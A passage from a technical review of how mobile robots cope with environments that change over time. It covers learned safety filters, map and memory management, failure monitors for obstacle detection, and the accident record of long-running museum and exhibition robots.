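| World model retrained on the policy's proposals | 84.8% |
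| The same, favouring new and poorly predicted cases | 88.3% |

Retraining the world model on the improved policy's behavior helped substantially. Performance dropped slightly when it was retrained on more of the original drives instead, though that drop could be chance. The world model's errors also fell over 19 rounds of self-training, with small setbacks between individual updates, so errors did not steadily build up from one round to the next.

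None of the six measures in these tests counts collisions. Success means ending within 3 m of the goal, and the others concern the path's length, its distance from the goal or its similarity to the recorded route. The world model also trains only on movements close to those of the original traveller, who presumably rarely walked into things. It therefore gets little real video of a robot heading for an obstacle and may predict collisions poorly. Xie and colleagues note that recorded data limits what the method can explore. They also ran the finished policy on a real robot in several streets, but they show example trips instead of failure rates.

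### Learning the wind around fixed obstacles

In *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026), only the model of how the robot moves learns during operation. The experiments used a 38-gram drone and a safety filter based on a control barrier function. Three fans blew air at 7.6 m/s across part of the drone's path. The two obstacles stayed in place, and the controller knew where they were.

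The filter starts with a standard model of the drone, and a small network learns the difference between the model's predictions and the drone's actual motion. The software also estimates a range for the network's error, using a form of conformal prediction that gives recent errors more weight because older errors may have occurred in different wind. The filter then allows for the worst disturbance within that range.

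In a simplified example, a drone is 1 m from an obstacle and the wind pushes it towards the obstacle at speed w. With α equal to 1 per second, the barrier condition limits the commanded speed to 1 − w. If the network estimates w at 0.3 m/s with a possible error of 0.2 m/s, the filter uses the worst case of 0.5 m/s, which limits the commanded speed to 0.5 m/s. Once more data has reduced the possible error to 0.05 m/s, the limit rises to 0.65 m/s. The real filter uses a more complex condition because a drone's motors control its acceleration rather than its speed.

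Pan and colleagues first simulated a robot circling a spherical obstacle while a changing force pushed it towards the obstacle and away again. The table gives averages over ten trials.

| Controller | Time inside the obstacle | Average distance from its surface |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case margin, no learned correction | 0% | 1.59 m |
| Earlier adaptive method, tuned by hand | 42.5% | 0.28 m |
| Neural Barriers, learning during the run | 0% | 0.36 m |
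| Neural Barriers, trained beforehand | 0% | 0.16 m |
| Neural Barriers, learning during the run, with a stricter error bound | 0% | 2.62 m |

The learning controller stayed safe while letting the robot get closer to obstacles than the worst-case controller did. The stricter version in the last row has the best mathematical support, but it kept the robot even further away than the controller without learning. The practical version estimates errors from differences between successive measurements, so its guarantee depends on how good those estimates are.

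In the drone flights, Pan and colleagues set the error range to contain the true disturbance 90% of the time. Over a 150-second flight, that allows 15 seconds in which the disturbance is outside the range. This need not cause a collision, because the drone may be far from an obstacle or the wind may be pushing it away from one, but the guarantee is much weaker than a 90% chance of flying safely for a year.

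In simulation, the error range contained the true disturbance less often than intended until the software had about ten seconds of data. Pan and colleagues therefore delayed the first training on the real drone until the software had collected 500 samples (about 4 seconds of flight) in one version and 2,400 (about 20 seconds) in another. The learned correction took effect only after that training, so a longer wait gives the network more varied data but leaves the drone without the correction for longer.

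For a wheeled robot, the equivalent of the wind is a heavy load or a newly polished floor. Online learning could restore a correct safety margin after such changes. It would not help if a chair had moved since someone entered its position, and it could even make a collision more likely. A worst-case margin sometimes happens to cover a small error in an obstacle's position, but a controller that has learned the disturbance accurately no longer keeps that extra room.

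## Maps and memories in places that change over months

A robot that stores a map of a building, or pictures taken along a route, keeps old examples of that building even if it never trains a network on them. When someone moves the furniture, the software can keep the old entries, replace them, or try to predict which ones will be correct at a given time. Engineers face a similar choice with a replay memory. Most of the real robots in these studies used hand-designed navigation methods. The newest studies test agents built on large language and vision models, but only in simulated homes.

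### Maps that fade and maps that follow a cycle

Giving observations less weight as they age is a compromise between keeping and replacing them. *A Survey of Map Construction and Management Methods for Single Embodied Agents* describes this scheme, called fading memory, and another in which each cell of a grid map has some probability of changing between occupied and free. For example, if a parked bed has a 1% chance of leaving in any hour and the robot does not return for 69 hours after seeing it, the map should give the bed about an even chance of still being there. Like discarding training examples, this rule would be dangerous for a glass door that the laser misses.

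Fading does not help with changes that keep coming back, such as a fire door that staff close every night. A cyclic map stores the probability that the doorway is blocked as a function of time:

p(t) = p₀ + a·cos(2π(t − t₀)/T)

Here p₀ is the long-run average, a is the size of the swing, t₀ is the time when a blockage is most likely and T is the length of the cycle. If the door is closed 90% of the time at 2 a.m. and 10% of the time at 2 p.m., then p₀ is 0.5 and a is 0.4. A map without the cycle would put the probability at 50% at every hour, which would not help a route planner. The full method, frequency map enhancement (FreMEn), finds the strongest cycles in the robot's observations and adds them together. Krajník, Pulido Fentanes and colleagues applied it to every cell of a grid map to generate maps for particular times, which their robot used to locate itself and plan routes.

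A model of repeating cycles cannot predict a one-time change. If a spot was free for 90 days and a cabinet has stood there for the last 10, a model that weights all 100 days equally estimates about a 10% chance of an obstacle there.

### Three months on one path

A comparison published in 2019 tested all three choices outdoors over three months. The robot, a small tracked vehicle with a camera and a searchlight, drove a short closed path through a forest park in Kralupy nad Vltavou, Czechia. It used teach-and-repeat navigation, in which a person first drives the robot along the path while it stores distinctive image features, here at 32 places. On later runs, the software matches the current camera image to the stored features, measures how far the view has shifted sideways, and steers to cancel the shift, all without a learned navigation policy.

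The researchers compared four main ways of managing the stored features.

| Strategy | Treatment of stored features |
|---|---|
| Static map | Keeps the features from the first drive |
| Latest map | Replaces them with features from the most recent run |
| Score-based map | Scores features by how well they match, and replaces the worst |
| FreMEn | Predicts each feature's score for the current time and uses the best |

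The robot drove with the first three maps in almost 200 sessions, in daylight and darkness and in weather from cloudless to light rain. With the static map, navigation worked steadily until the light changed a lot, for instance from day to night, and then failed. With the latest map, the robot handled the change of light but drifted off the path after several runs. With the score-based map, it kept going through sessions that began in late afternoon and ended at night.

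For a fair comparison the researchers then replayed the images from 178 runs through the software, once for each strategy and setting. A person had marked the true sideways shift γ in the images, so the error for each image was

ε = |δ − γ|

where δ is the shift that the software calculated, in pixels. FreMEn had the smallest errors and the score-based map came second, and paired statistical tests supported the ranking. In their best versions, both strategies exchanged only 5% of the 500 features at each place after a run.

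Both also worked best when they penalised features for wrong matches but not for failing to match at all. This is probably also why the cyclic strategy performed best. A branch that the camera cannot see at midnight will be visible again at noon, so deleting it after one bad night loses a useful feature. FreMEn keeps features for both conditions and selects the ones that suit the hour, whereas the latest map has to start again every evening and morning.

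The latest map drifts for a different reason. Before the software stores a new feature, it corrects the feature's position by the shift it has just calculated, so any error in that shift enters the map and carries over to the next run. If each run added an independent error of about 2 pixels, the typical error after 178 runs would be about 27 pixels. Exchanging 5% of the features slows the drift, because at least half of the original features remain after ten runs. The researchers attributed the errors to causes including blurred images in poor light, a slow computer and a cheap camera.

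I think the ranking of the strategies is more likely to hold on a working robot than the size of FreMEn's advantage, because FreMEn never steered the robot during these sessions.

In a replay, a steering error does not affect the next image, although it would on a real path. Three months is too short to show a yearly cycle. The measure covers how well the robot could follow its path and does not include collisions.

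### Passages that close together

Changes in one place can also be linked to changes in another. *Long-Term Robot Navigation in Indoor Environments Estimating Patterns in Traversability Changes* (Nardi and Stachniss, 2019) gives the example of an office where an open kitchen door suggests that people are having coffee and have closed their own doors. The robot stores the building as a network of passages. After each trip, it counts how often each passage was open or blocked, and how often each pair of passages was in each combination of open and blocked.

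Suppose doors A and B are each closed half the time, and both are closed on 45% of trips. If the doors were unrelated, both would be closed on 25% of trips. When the robot finds A closed, the software multiplies the probability that B is closed by the ratio of these figures, 0.45/0.25 = 1.8, which raises it from 0.5 to 0.9. The robot can then take another route without going to check B. For the largest building tested, a hospital layout with 55 passages, the model needs 1,540 small tables. A single table of every combination of open and blocked passages would need about 36 million billion entries.

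To choose a route, the software simulates 50 trips through buildings that fit its predictions and compares the average distances. Early on, it also favours routes that would reveal more about the building. This preference shrinks by 5% with each trip and is almost gone after 100 trips.

Nardi and Stachniss tested the method on the layouts of three offices and the hospital, with simulated blockages, for 500 trips in each. They compared it with a planner that assumes every passage is open until the robot finds it blocked. The learned model began to help after about 100 trips, and by the end they report paths about 30% shorter. Their graphs show only the distance beyond the best possible route, so the 30% may apply to that extra distance and not to the whole journey. If the best route is 100 m and the simple planner's robot drives 120 m, a 30% cut in the extra distance would give a journey of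 114 m, while a 30% cut in the whole journey would give 84 m, which is impossible because it is shorter than the best route.

The simulated buildings were also unusually repetitive, since the robot met the same sequence of 25 tasks and blockage patterns 20 times. More importantly for environments that change over time, the model assumes that the order of the trips does not matter, so it treats a passage that builders closed for good last week the same as one that happens to be closed on a few trips out of a hundred. A wrong prediction only makes the robot backtrack, because it observes each passage when it reaches the junction.

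### How a wrong position corrupts the map

A robot must know where it is to update its map, and an outdated map makes it harder for the robot to work out its position. Suppose a corridor ends in a wall at 6.0 m and the robot is at 2.0 m.

1. Staff rearrange the goods along the corridor. The laser scan no longer fits the stored map well, and the robot's estimate of its position slips back to 1.5 m.
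2. The laser correctly measures 4.0 m to the end wall. The software adds this to the wrong position and writes a wall into the map at 5.5 m, where the floor is free.
3. To update its position, the software looks for a place from which a wall would be 4.0 m away. The false wall fits a robot at 1.5 m, so the map now supports the error that created it.
4. The robot records other objects half a metre out of place too, and any new error adds to the old one.

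If the estimate is instead too far forward, at 2.5 m, the software puts the wall at 6.5 m. The beam then appears to pass through the real wall at 6.0 m, and the software may erase that wall from the map.

*Safe and Robust Map Updating for Long-Term Operations in Dynamic Environments* (Stefanini, Ciancolini and colleagues, 2023) interrupts this loop with a hand-designed check. The software calculates what each laser beam should measure according to the map and finds the percentage of beams that disagree. If up to 75% disagree, it continues to update the map. Between 75% and 90%, it pauses updating but lets the robot keep driving while it tries to recover its position. At 90% or more, the robot stops and the software re-estimates its position by fitting the scan to the map. During normal updating, a map cell changes only if more than seven of its last ten records indicate a change, which keeps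 passers-by out of the map.

In one simulation by Stefanini and colleagues, the robot's initial position estimate was wrong by half a metre. The software made no map updates for about 20 seconds, until the robot had recovered its position, and then began to record the boxes that had moved. They also ran the robot through 100 successive versions of a simulated warehouse, assuming that its initial position estimate was always close to correct. With the updated maps, the average position error stayed below 10 cm and the largest was 40 cm. With the original map, errors could exceed 50 cm, and the largest was over a metre. A test on recordings from a real robot covered only four arrangements of an 80 m² laboratory. These were so similar that updating the map made little difference to the certainty of the position estimate.

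The check cannot distinguish a wrong position from a large real change, since in both cases many beams don't match the map. After a major refit, the software would not update the map even though it was badly out of date, and Stefanini and colleagues accept that someone would have to map the place again. The check can also miss a wrong position. If the robot's estimated position is off by half a metre along a long bare corridor, most beams still match the map because they hit side walls that look the same all the way along. Fewer than 75% of the beams would fail to match, so the software could add the end wall to the map in the wrong place.

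A robot that trains a network on positions from its own map would pass these errors on to the network, where nobody can simply delete them.

### Old memories in simulated homes

Newer agents store objects and pictures along with the floor plan, and a large model selects which of them to use. *EvoNav-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when those memories go out of date. An agent has to find three to five objects in turn in a simulated home. Before each new search, there is a 50% chance that one room changes without the agent being told. The software usually picks a room that a robot would already have visited, and avoids the one it would be in at the time. In half of the changes, a single large object moves, along with anything on it. In 40%, the whole room changes but groups such as a desk and its chair stay together, and in 10%, every object moves separately.

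The researchers tested three published agents. UniGoal stores objects and their relations as a graph, 3D-Mem stores pictures of explored areas, and MSGNav combines a graph with pictures and checks whether it has reached the target. The researchers also wrote three simple methods of their own, which all explore again when the free floor no longer matches the map. The table gives the share of searches that ended within 2 m of the target. In these tests, the simulator supplied perfect object labels.

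| Method | Target had moved | Target had not moved |
|---|---|---|
| UniGoal | 12.8% | 18.7% |
| 3D-Mem | 40.4% | 56.0% |
| MSGNav | 51.4% | 64.5% |
| Keep all remembered objects | 54.1% | 65.1% |
| Clear the memory before each search | 60.6% | 61.4% |
| Keep objects, but delete one that is not there on arrival | 68.8% | 66.3% |

3D-Mem scored about 16 percentage points lower when the target had moved, and MSGNav about 13 points lower. The method that cleared its memory scored less than one point lower. Its lead over keeping everything is less certain than it looks, because it amounts to only seven of about 109 moved targets. Deleting an object from memory after failing to find it succeeded on 16 more moved targets than keeping everything, and did no worse when the target had stayed in place.

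Moved targets may also have been harder to find for other reasons, so Wang and colleagues ran a separate test. They showed each agent the target in advance, then ran the same search in an unchanged home and in a changed one. In the unchanged homes, keeping old objects in memory worked better than clearing them. In the changed homes, success fell by only 2.2 points for the method that cleared its memory but by much more for the methods that kept theirs, and simply keeping everything worked worse than clearing it.

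Recognition errors hurt performance at least as much as outdated memories did. When the agents had to recognise objects with ordinary vision models, the result for the method that kept everything fell from 61.1% to 42.2% over all searches. MSGNav, which is designed to tolerate recognition errors, did best with 54.8%.

The benchmark excludes obstacle avoidance by design. The home does not change during a search, and the simulator supplies the map of free floor. Most of the agents jump between points on a route planned by the simulator, so they could hardly collide with furniture.

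### Consolidated notes in homes that stay the same

In *NavHarness*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a large benefit from long-term memory. Their agent uses a general-purpose model that has no navigation training and reads maps and notes through software tools. After a series of searches, a separate session of the model rewrites the records as a short set of notes on the house, its rooms and useful ways of finding things.

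The consolidation experiment used 36 simulated houses, with ten tours of each spread over simulated days. Both versions of the agent kept their maps and records of individual searches, but only one also had the consolidated notes. The notes raised the success rate from 72.8% to 80.5%, a gain of 7.7 points (95% confidence interval 6.3 to 9.1). Routes also became more efficient.

The houses are scans of real homes in which no object moves and nobody walks about, and Zhao and colleagues list changing environments as future work. The result therefore shows that well-organised memory helps while it remains accurate. This is consistent with EvoNav-Bench, where keeping old objects in memory also helped as long as the home stayed the same.

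Even in a static house, some notes were wrong or incomplete. In one case the notes listed only one mirror, so the agent went downstairs to it, although the photograph of its target showed a different one. The agent then read the original record of an earlier failed search, which included a wall that nobody had checked, and found the right mirror after 468 steps. The version without notes took 156 steps. False reports of success can also enter the notes. A second model session checks each claim, but its verdicts were right in only 90.7% of cases, compared with 82.6% for accepting every claim. AllDayNav's picture memory could also keep outdated pictures.

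Keeping the original records alongside the summary made the recovery possible. In a home that changes, the agent would also need to know when each record was made and to check it on arrival, as the most successful method in EvoNav-Bench did.

### Lost time and lost safety

The main results of these studies were steering errors, distance, map accuracy or success in finding things, rather than collisions. A robot can do badly on all four measures without hitting anything.

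Suppose a trolley that used to stand on the left of a corridor now stands on the right. The old map still shows it on the left, so the planner routes the robot to the right. If the laser detects the trolley there, the robot stops or steers around it, so the outdated map only delays it.

If the obstacle is a glass partition instead of a trolley, the laser does not detect it, and the robot avoids it only because an engineer has drawn it into the map by hand. If the hospital moves the partition two metres, the planner may send the robot straight through its new position, and no live measurement will show that the route is blocked. The same applies to a downward staircase if the robot has no sensor pointed at the floor, or to a table top above the height of the laser. A learned barrier function or policy that relies on stored positions has this weakness even for obstacles that the robot's sensors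 can detect, such as the moved chair.

An old map can also cause a collision with something that has not moved, because the robot can lose its place when enough of the surrounding furniture has moved. Suppose a map correctly marks a staircase, with a keep-out zone extending 50 cm from the top. The robot applies the zone according to where it believes it is, so a position error of 40 cm, the largest with the updated maps in the simulated warehouse, would still leave it 10 cm from the edge. An error of more than a metre, which occurred with the original map, could take the robot over the edge while the software showed it outside the zone.

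## Tests of monitors that warn when a learned component is unreliable

A monitor estimates, while the robot runs, whether another component's output is reliable. A robot gets no error message when it loses track of its position. It also gets none when its detector misses a foam seat, because the detector's output is the same as for empty floor. A monitor therefore needs evidence that the other component lacks, such as a second sensor, a record of past mistakes or disagreement between several networks. The most detailed tests on mobile robots used learned monitors to check hand-designed obstacle detection over distances of one or two kilometres. Most tests of monitors for learned control took place in simulation or on robots that handle objects.

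### Finding mistakes with a second sensor

Rabiee and Biswas (2019), in *IVOA*, built a monitor for a robot that detects obstacles with two cameras. The detector uses geometry rather than learning. It matches the same spot in both images and uses the shift between them to calculate the spot's distance, so blank walls and shiny floors can mislead it. During the monitor's training, the robot also carried a depth camera.

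1. A person drives the robot by joystick while it records camera images and depth readings.
2. For each point on a grid on the floor ahead, the software checks whether each system reports free floor within 10 cm.
3. It cuts out the patch of the camera image around that point, 100 by 100 pixels, and labels it by comparing the two answers.
4. A neural network learns to predict the label from the patch alone.

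| | Depth camera reports free floor | Depth camera reports an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Camera pair reports free floor | Correctly free | Missed obstacle |
| Camera pair reports an obstacle | False obstacle | Correctly detected |

After training, the robot no longer needs the depth camera. The network processes each patch 20 times, with a different random half of the units in two layers switched off each time. If the 20 outputs vary too much, the software makes no prediction for that patch.

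In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) built an earlier monitor for a drone. It gave one failure score for the whole image. If the score was above 0.5, the drone moved sideways or up and down for about three seconds to get pictures under different conditions. IVOA's labels also show where the mistake is and whether it is a missed obstacle or a false one. A planner could use this information to brake for a missed obstacle and only take a second look at a false one.

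### How well IVOA predicted mistakes

The data came from more than 1.4 km of driving with a Jackal robot and contained about 120,000 images and 6 million patches. The indoor drives covered tile and carpet in several buildings, and the outdoor drives covered asphalt, concrete and tile, both wet and dry. Accuracy averaged over the four labels was about 90% on all the test data and above 96% on the 70% with the least uncertainty. Rabiee and Biswas report that the network caught "a significant portion" of the failures both indoors and outdoors. The average could be this high even if accuracy was lower for missed obstacles, which matter most for safety.

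When the network failed to predict a mistake, it still detected the obstacle. If the camera pair has just shown free floor at that spot, the contradiction alone is a reason for the robot to slow down.

Reflections and dark strips along the bottom of walls caused most of the detector's mistakes. Polishing a hospital's floors or changing its lamps therefore changes the conditions that mislead the detector. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) sorted the collisions of a learned policy in simulated offices and found partly similar problems, with thin protruding objects, featureless surfaces and misjudged narrow gaps.

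Rabiee and Biswas also trained the monitor for a different stereo detector. In one scene, both detectors mistook a reflection for a hole in the floor, but only the original one missed a blank wall. The monitor correctly predicted each detector's mistakes. Its training labels describe the mistakes of one detector, so engineers who update a detector also have to retrain its monitor. The monitor made all these predictions on recorded drives, so it never steered the robot.

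### Planning around likely failures

In a later study, Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2021), in *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, connected a monitor of this kind to a route planner. One network marks the image patches where the measured depth is probably wrong. Another learns from records of past failures which of these errors actually stop the robot or cause a collision. The planner stores a travel time and a failure probability for each passage, and updates the odds of failure when the networks predict trouble:

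new odds = old odds × (odds suggested by the image ÷ odds assumed at the start)

If the robot starts by assuming a 1% chance of failure in every passage, one image that suggests a 50% chance raises the estimate to 50%, and a second such image raises it to 99%. The rule counts the two images as independent evidence, which is doubtful if both show the same patch of glare.

The researchers compared this planner with one that only counts past failures in each passage, and so avoids a passage only after failing there. They used a real Husky robot at two indoor sites and a simulated car in a city. None of these places were in the training data.

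| Test | Tasks | Completed with the monitor | Completed by counting failures | Severe failures avoided, monitor and counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor maze | 11 | 100% | 73% | 5 and 3 of 5 |
| Floor of a building | 20 | 100% | 80% | 9 and 5 of 9 |
| Simulated city | 100 | 97% | 83% | 14 and 9 of 15 |

Severe failures include collisions, and milder ones include stopping for an obstacle that wasn't there. Counting both kinds, there were 3 failures in simulation with the monitor and 17 without it. The real-robot tests were small, but their results also favored the monitor.

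Detours added little time. On tasks that both planners completed, the monitored robot took between 0.98 and 1.04 times as long as a planner that knew the true failure rates. The same would hold in a hospital only where a second route exists, and a ward at the end of a single corridor has none. Avoiding a corridor also limits what the robot can learn. If staff fit blinds that remove the glare, a robot that no longer uses the corridor collects no images that could lower its estimate of the failure rate there.

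### A threshold from 99 past errors

Most monitors output a number, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the robot reacts. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from past errors. Suppose engineers measure the true distance to 99 obstacles, record how far off the detector was each time, and find that the 95th smallest error is 19 cm. Keeping the robot an extra 19 cm from the next obstacle then covers the detector's error with a probability of at least 95%.

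This is because the new error, if nothing distinguishes it from the 99 old ones, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined sorted list. In 95 of those places it is no larger than the 95th smallest old error. For n past errors and a permitted miss rate δ, the threshold is the past error at position (1 − δ)(n + 1), rounded up, in ascending order. The argument works for any detector because a poor one gets a wider margin.

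It requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 100 errors is equally likely. Environment drift breaks this condition. Suppose the errors were spread evenly between 0 and 20 cm, but after new lamps are installed they are spread evenly between 0 and 40 cm. The 19 cm margin now covers only 19/40 of them, or about 48%, which is close to the 45% minimum given by the total variation bound.

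Even without drift, the 95% is an average over all obstacles. If wheelchairs make up 3% of them, the margin could be too small for every wheelchair. If the detector misses an obstacle completely, the robot has no reported distance to add a margin to.

### Margins that follow the errors

Adaptive versions change the margin as new errors come in. A simple rule that aims for 5% of errors to exceed the margin widens it by 1.9 cm after each error that does and narrows it by 0.1 cm after each one that does not. The steps balance out when one error in 20 exceeds the margin, so the margin widens when the detector gets worse.

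This rule has a guarantee that survives drift. Assume that no error is ever larger than 40 cm. The margin widens only when an error exceeds it, so it can never pass 41.9 cm, and from a start of 19 cm it can grow by at most 22.9 cm. If M of the next 1,000 errors exceed the margin, its total change in centimetres is

1.9·M − 0.1·(1,000 − M) = 2M − 100

This is at most 22.9, so M is at most 61. The margin therefore fails for at most 6.1% of the obstacles, whatever happens to the lamps.

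The rule no longer offers a 95% chance of success on the next obstacle, because the 61 failures could all fall in the first days after a refit. The rule also needs the true error after every prediction, which a robot with a single camera never gets. Pan and colleagues' drone could measure its errors from its own motion, but errors in obstacle distances need another check, such as a depth camera.

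### Rejecting uncertain predictions

*Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Kim, Kee and Panagou, 2025) presents Online Adaptive CBF, which adjusts α, the constant in the barrier condition. A low α makes the robot slow, while a high α can bring it so close to an obstacle that no available command is safe. If the monitor warns that a prediction is unreliable, the robot does not use it.

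At each update, the software evaluates a batch of values for α. Three networks predict how risky each value would be and how much time it would lose. Predictions from networks with different random starting weights tend to be similar in familiar situations and to differ in unfamiliar ones, so the software rejects any value for which the predictions differ too much. For each remaining value, it takes the network that predicts the most risk, averages the worst 5% of that network's predicted outcomes, and rejects the value if the average is too risky. It then uses the remaining value with the best predicted progress.

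Kim and colleagues used conformal prediction to set the limit on disagreement, based on 200,000 simulated runs for each type of robot. They recorded the largest disagreement in each run and chose a limit that at least 95% of new runs from the same source should stay below, so at most 5% of runs under familiar conditions should raise a false alarm. This method does not guarantee that the monitor will catch any unfamiliar situations, because an infinitely high limit would also meet the 95% requirement but never raise an alarm.

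The test consisted of 100 simulated trials with a wheeled robot. A failure was either a collision or a moment when the filter found no permitted command.

| Setting of α | Failures | Average time to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, low | 0% | 31.1 s |
| Fixed, high | 39% | 10.3 s |
| Adaptive, closest-obstacle inputs | 11% | 23.9 s |
| Adaptive, all obstacles in sensor range | 0% | 10.8 s |

Both adaptive versions had the same uncertainty checks, but one failed in 11% of trials, probably because an obstacle missing from the networks' inputs cannot make their predictions differ. The simulator supplied every obstacle's position, and Kim and colleagues note that real hardware would require further work on sensing errors.

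### Testing the brakes before they are needed

In *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2022) have the robot collect a new measurement when it is too uncertain. A robot that learns from its own driving how it moves has plenty of data on ordinary driving but little on braking, so its estimate is weakest for the command it needs in an emergency. The software compares the estimated effect of the safe command with that estimate's margin of error. While the effect is clearly larger, the robot has a command it can use to stay safe. When the two come close, the robot briefly carries out the safe command, records what happens and adds the result to its data.

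In one simulation, a car with a target speed of 24 m/s followed another driving at 14 m/s and had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind it. The software used the wrong values for the car's mass and rolling resistance. With an ordinary filter, the car followed too closely. A learning filter that recorded data only at regular intervals had no permitted commands left as the car neared the one ahead. The full method kept the required distance but did some test braking that traffic did not require. It needed no test braking when it had good data from the start.

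The method responds to gaps in the data but does not detect drift. Its margin of error depends on which speeds, distances and commands the data cover, not on when the robot collected them. If cleaners polish the floor, the margin stays small at speeds the robot has already tested, so the software does not repeat the braking tests. A hospital robot would have to discard old measurements or repeat the tests on a schedule. The method also assumes that the barrier function is valid, so test braking would not reveal that a chair had moved.

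### Monitors that go out of date

A monitor trained on a fixed set of examples can become unreliable along with the detector it checks, and the evidence largely supports this concern. Rabiee and colleagues' predictor identified just over 70% of failures in an unfamiliar simulated city, and most of its errors involved causes that looked very different from the training examples. The check for unfamiliar states on Yu and colleagues' robot had the same weakness.

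*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports results for monitors of learned policies on a real robot that handles objects. It scores them by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing scores 0.5. A monitor that measures how far the current data lie from the training data scored 0.78 on familiar kitchen tasks and 0.63 on new ones, losing about half of its advantage over guessing. On tasks with cubes, the same monitor scored 0.68 on both familiar and new tasks.

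A monitor's design also affects how well it works in a new place. Rabiee and colleagues compared their monitor with a simpler one trained on whole images. The simpler monitor did as well as theirs in the city where it was trained, but much worse in a new city. A small patch of glare looks much the same in any building, whereas a whole image lets a network recognise the place, much as some navigation policies memorise a route.

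When the environment changes, a second sensor can supply new labels for retraining the monitor, as long as it detects what the first sensor misses. After a refit, for example, a hospital could send one robot with a depth camera through the ward, retrain the monitor on the new patches and copy it to the other robots. Nobody would have to label anything by hand, and 1.4 km of driving has produced 6 million patches.

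IVOA's labeling procedure fails when the cameras and the depth sensor miss the same obstacle. If neither detects a glass partition, the procedure labels the patch "correctly free" and trains the monitor not to warn about it. The depth camera in that study also works badly in strong sunlight, so the corridors with the most glare could yield the fewest labels. Retraining can also make a monitor miss failures it used to catch, so the new version needs to be compared with the old one, as an updated detector does. Neither IVOA nor the route-planning study retrained a monitor after a building had changed. A robot that carries the depth sensor in everyday use has the simpler option of stopping for whatever that sensor detects.

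### The cost of false alarms

Lowering a monitor's warning threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms, and *Progress Probes P²* (2026) judges monitors by this trade-off. Some recent results look good on both counts. *RoboMonitor* (2026) reports 40 trials with a real packing robot in which the monitor caught 15 of 18 failures, the robot recovered from 13 of those 15, and no recovery was triggered without cause. With no false alarms in 40 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7% per trial. The monitor also takes about 0.2 seconds to process its input, and a delivery robot moving at 1 m/s would travel 20 cm in that time.

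False alarms matter more when real failures are rare. Suppose a hospital robot passes through 1,000 sections of corridor a day and would hit something in one of them. Its monitor catches 80% of such cases and raises a false alarm in 2% of the others. That makes about 20 false alarms a day and an average of 0.8 true ones. If each alarm stops the robot for two minutes, the hospital loses about 42 minutes of robot time a day, or 52 minutes for each collision prevented. That delay is reasonable to protect a patient but excessive to protect a waste bin. If half the warnings come too late for the robot to stop, the time lost per collision prevented doubles.

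*RESCUE* (2026) assessed whether monitors' warnings were worth acting on in 1,562 runs of learned robot policies, using about 128,000 simulated alternatives to compare what happened with and without an intervention. Some monitors that scored well on detection and timing were not worth acting on after the study accounted for false alarms, the rarity of failures and the downsides of intervening. The result also depended on which intervention was available.

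The robot's response to a warning deserves as much testing as the monitor. Robots usually stop, but one that stops in a narrow hospital corridor can block a bed on its way to surgery. LiReN's supervisor could use a warning to start a recovery behaviour. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes FORTRESS, a system for mobile robots that uses large general-purpose models to generate a fallback plan on the spot. It accepts a plan as safe if the plan does not come close to a known failure, so it gives little protection against a hazard that is new to the building.

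Drift can also suddenly change the false alarm rate. If new lamps make every image look unfamiliar, a monitor that measures unfamiliarity will raise alarms throughout the ward, even if the detector still works. With alarms in half of the 1,000 sections, the two-minute stops would add up to nearly 17 hours a day. Staff would probably switch the monitor off, and the robot would then have no warning of any mistakes the new lamps cause.

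## The record of robots in long service, including accidents

Robots with hand-designed navigation have worked among the public for months, and delivery companies now report that their fleets have travelled millions of miles. A long record is evidence about learned navigation only if the robots used it, and the delivery companies have said little publicly about which parts of their robots are learned.

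### Three deployments with hand-designed obstacle avoidance

| Robots | Time in service | Distance | Failures and help from people | Learned parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhino, in a museum in Bonn | 6 days | Over 18 km | 1 software-related collision | None reported |
| Up to 11 guides at the Swiss national exhibition | 159 days, 13,313 robot-hours | 3,316 km | 870 failures that stopped a robot until someone helped | None in navigation |
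| STRANDS robots in offices and a care home | 104 days over four deployments | 116 km | 43 separate runs, and at least 325 requests for help in 2015 | Route planning, models of people and objects |

The robot Rhino worked in a museum in the late 1990s, among obstacles its sensors could not detect, such as glass cases, metal bars and staircases. Fox (1999), in *Long-term Experiments in Dynamic Environments*, explains that the collision avoidance software took these obstacles from a map and used the robot's estimated position to keep clear of them. In the one software-related collision, the error in that estimate was slightly larger than the 30 cm safety margin, and Rhino hit one of these obstacles, which had not moved.

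After analysing the collision, the team wrote a new filter that ignores sensor readings reflected by people and other objects missing from the map. A second robot, Minerva, used it in a Washington museum for 13 days and 44 km, and Fox reports that it operated reliably. This distance is too short to show that the filter helped. At Rhino's rate of one collision in 18 km, a robot would average 2.4 collisions in 44 km but still have a 9% chance of none. Fox calls the museum evidence anecdotal. The team also tested its filters on Rhino's recorded sensor data, with extra errors added.

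The Swiss exhibition robots of 2002 have a much longer record. Six to eleven of them at a time guided visitors around a hall of about 320 m². Their builders recorded 870 critical failures, one every 3.8 km, counting a failure as critical if it stopped a robot until a person intervened. The robot lost track of its position in 504 of these. Of the rest, 190 were other software failures and 176 were hardware faults. Most of the position failures happened because visitors or untrained staff moved a robot without disconnecting its motors, so its wheel measurements no longer matched its true movement.

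The count leaves out cases where a robot stopped too close to an object to continue and staff pushed it clear. It also has no category for collisions. The 13,313 hours are therefore good evidence of how often the robots broke down, but not of how often they touched somebody. The robots moved slowly, at 10 cm per second on average and never above 60. Each had two laser scanners, eight bumpers and a second processor that could stop the motors if the main one failed.

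The robots drove all 3,316 km in one hall. If a round of the exhibits was 50 m long, they completed about 66,000 rounds. The crowd changed constantly, but there is no evidence that the layout changed much. A hospital that moves its beds and trolleys every week could test a robot on more arrangements in a month than this hall did.

### Twenty-eight days without an expert

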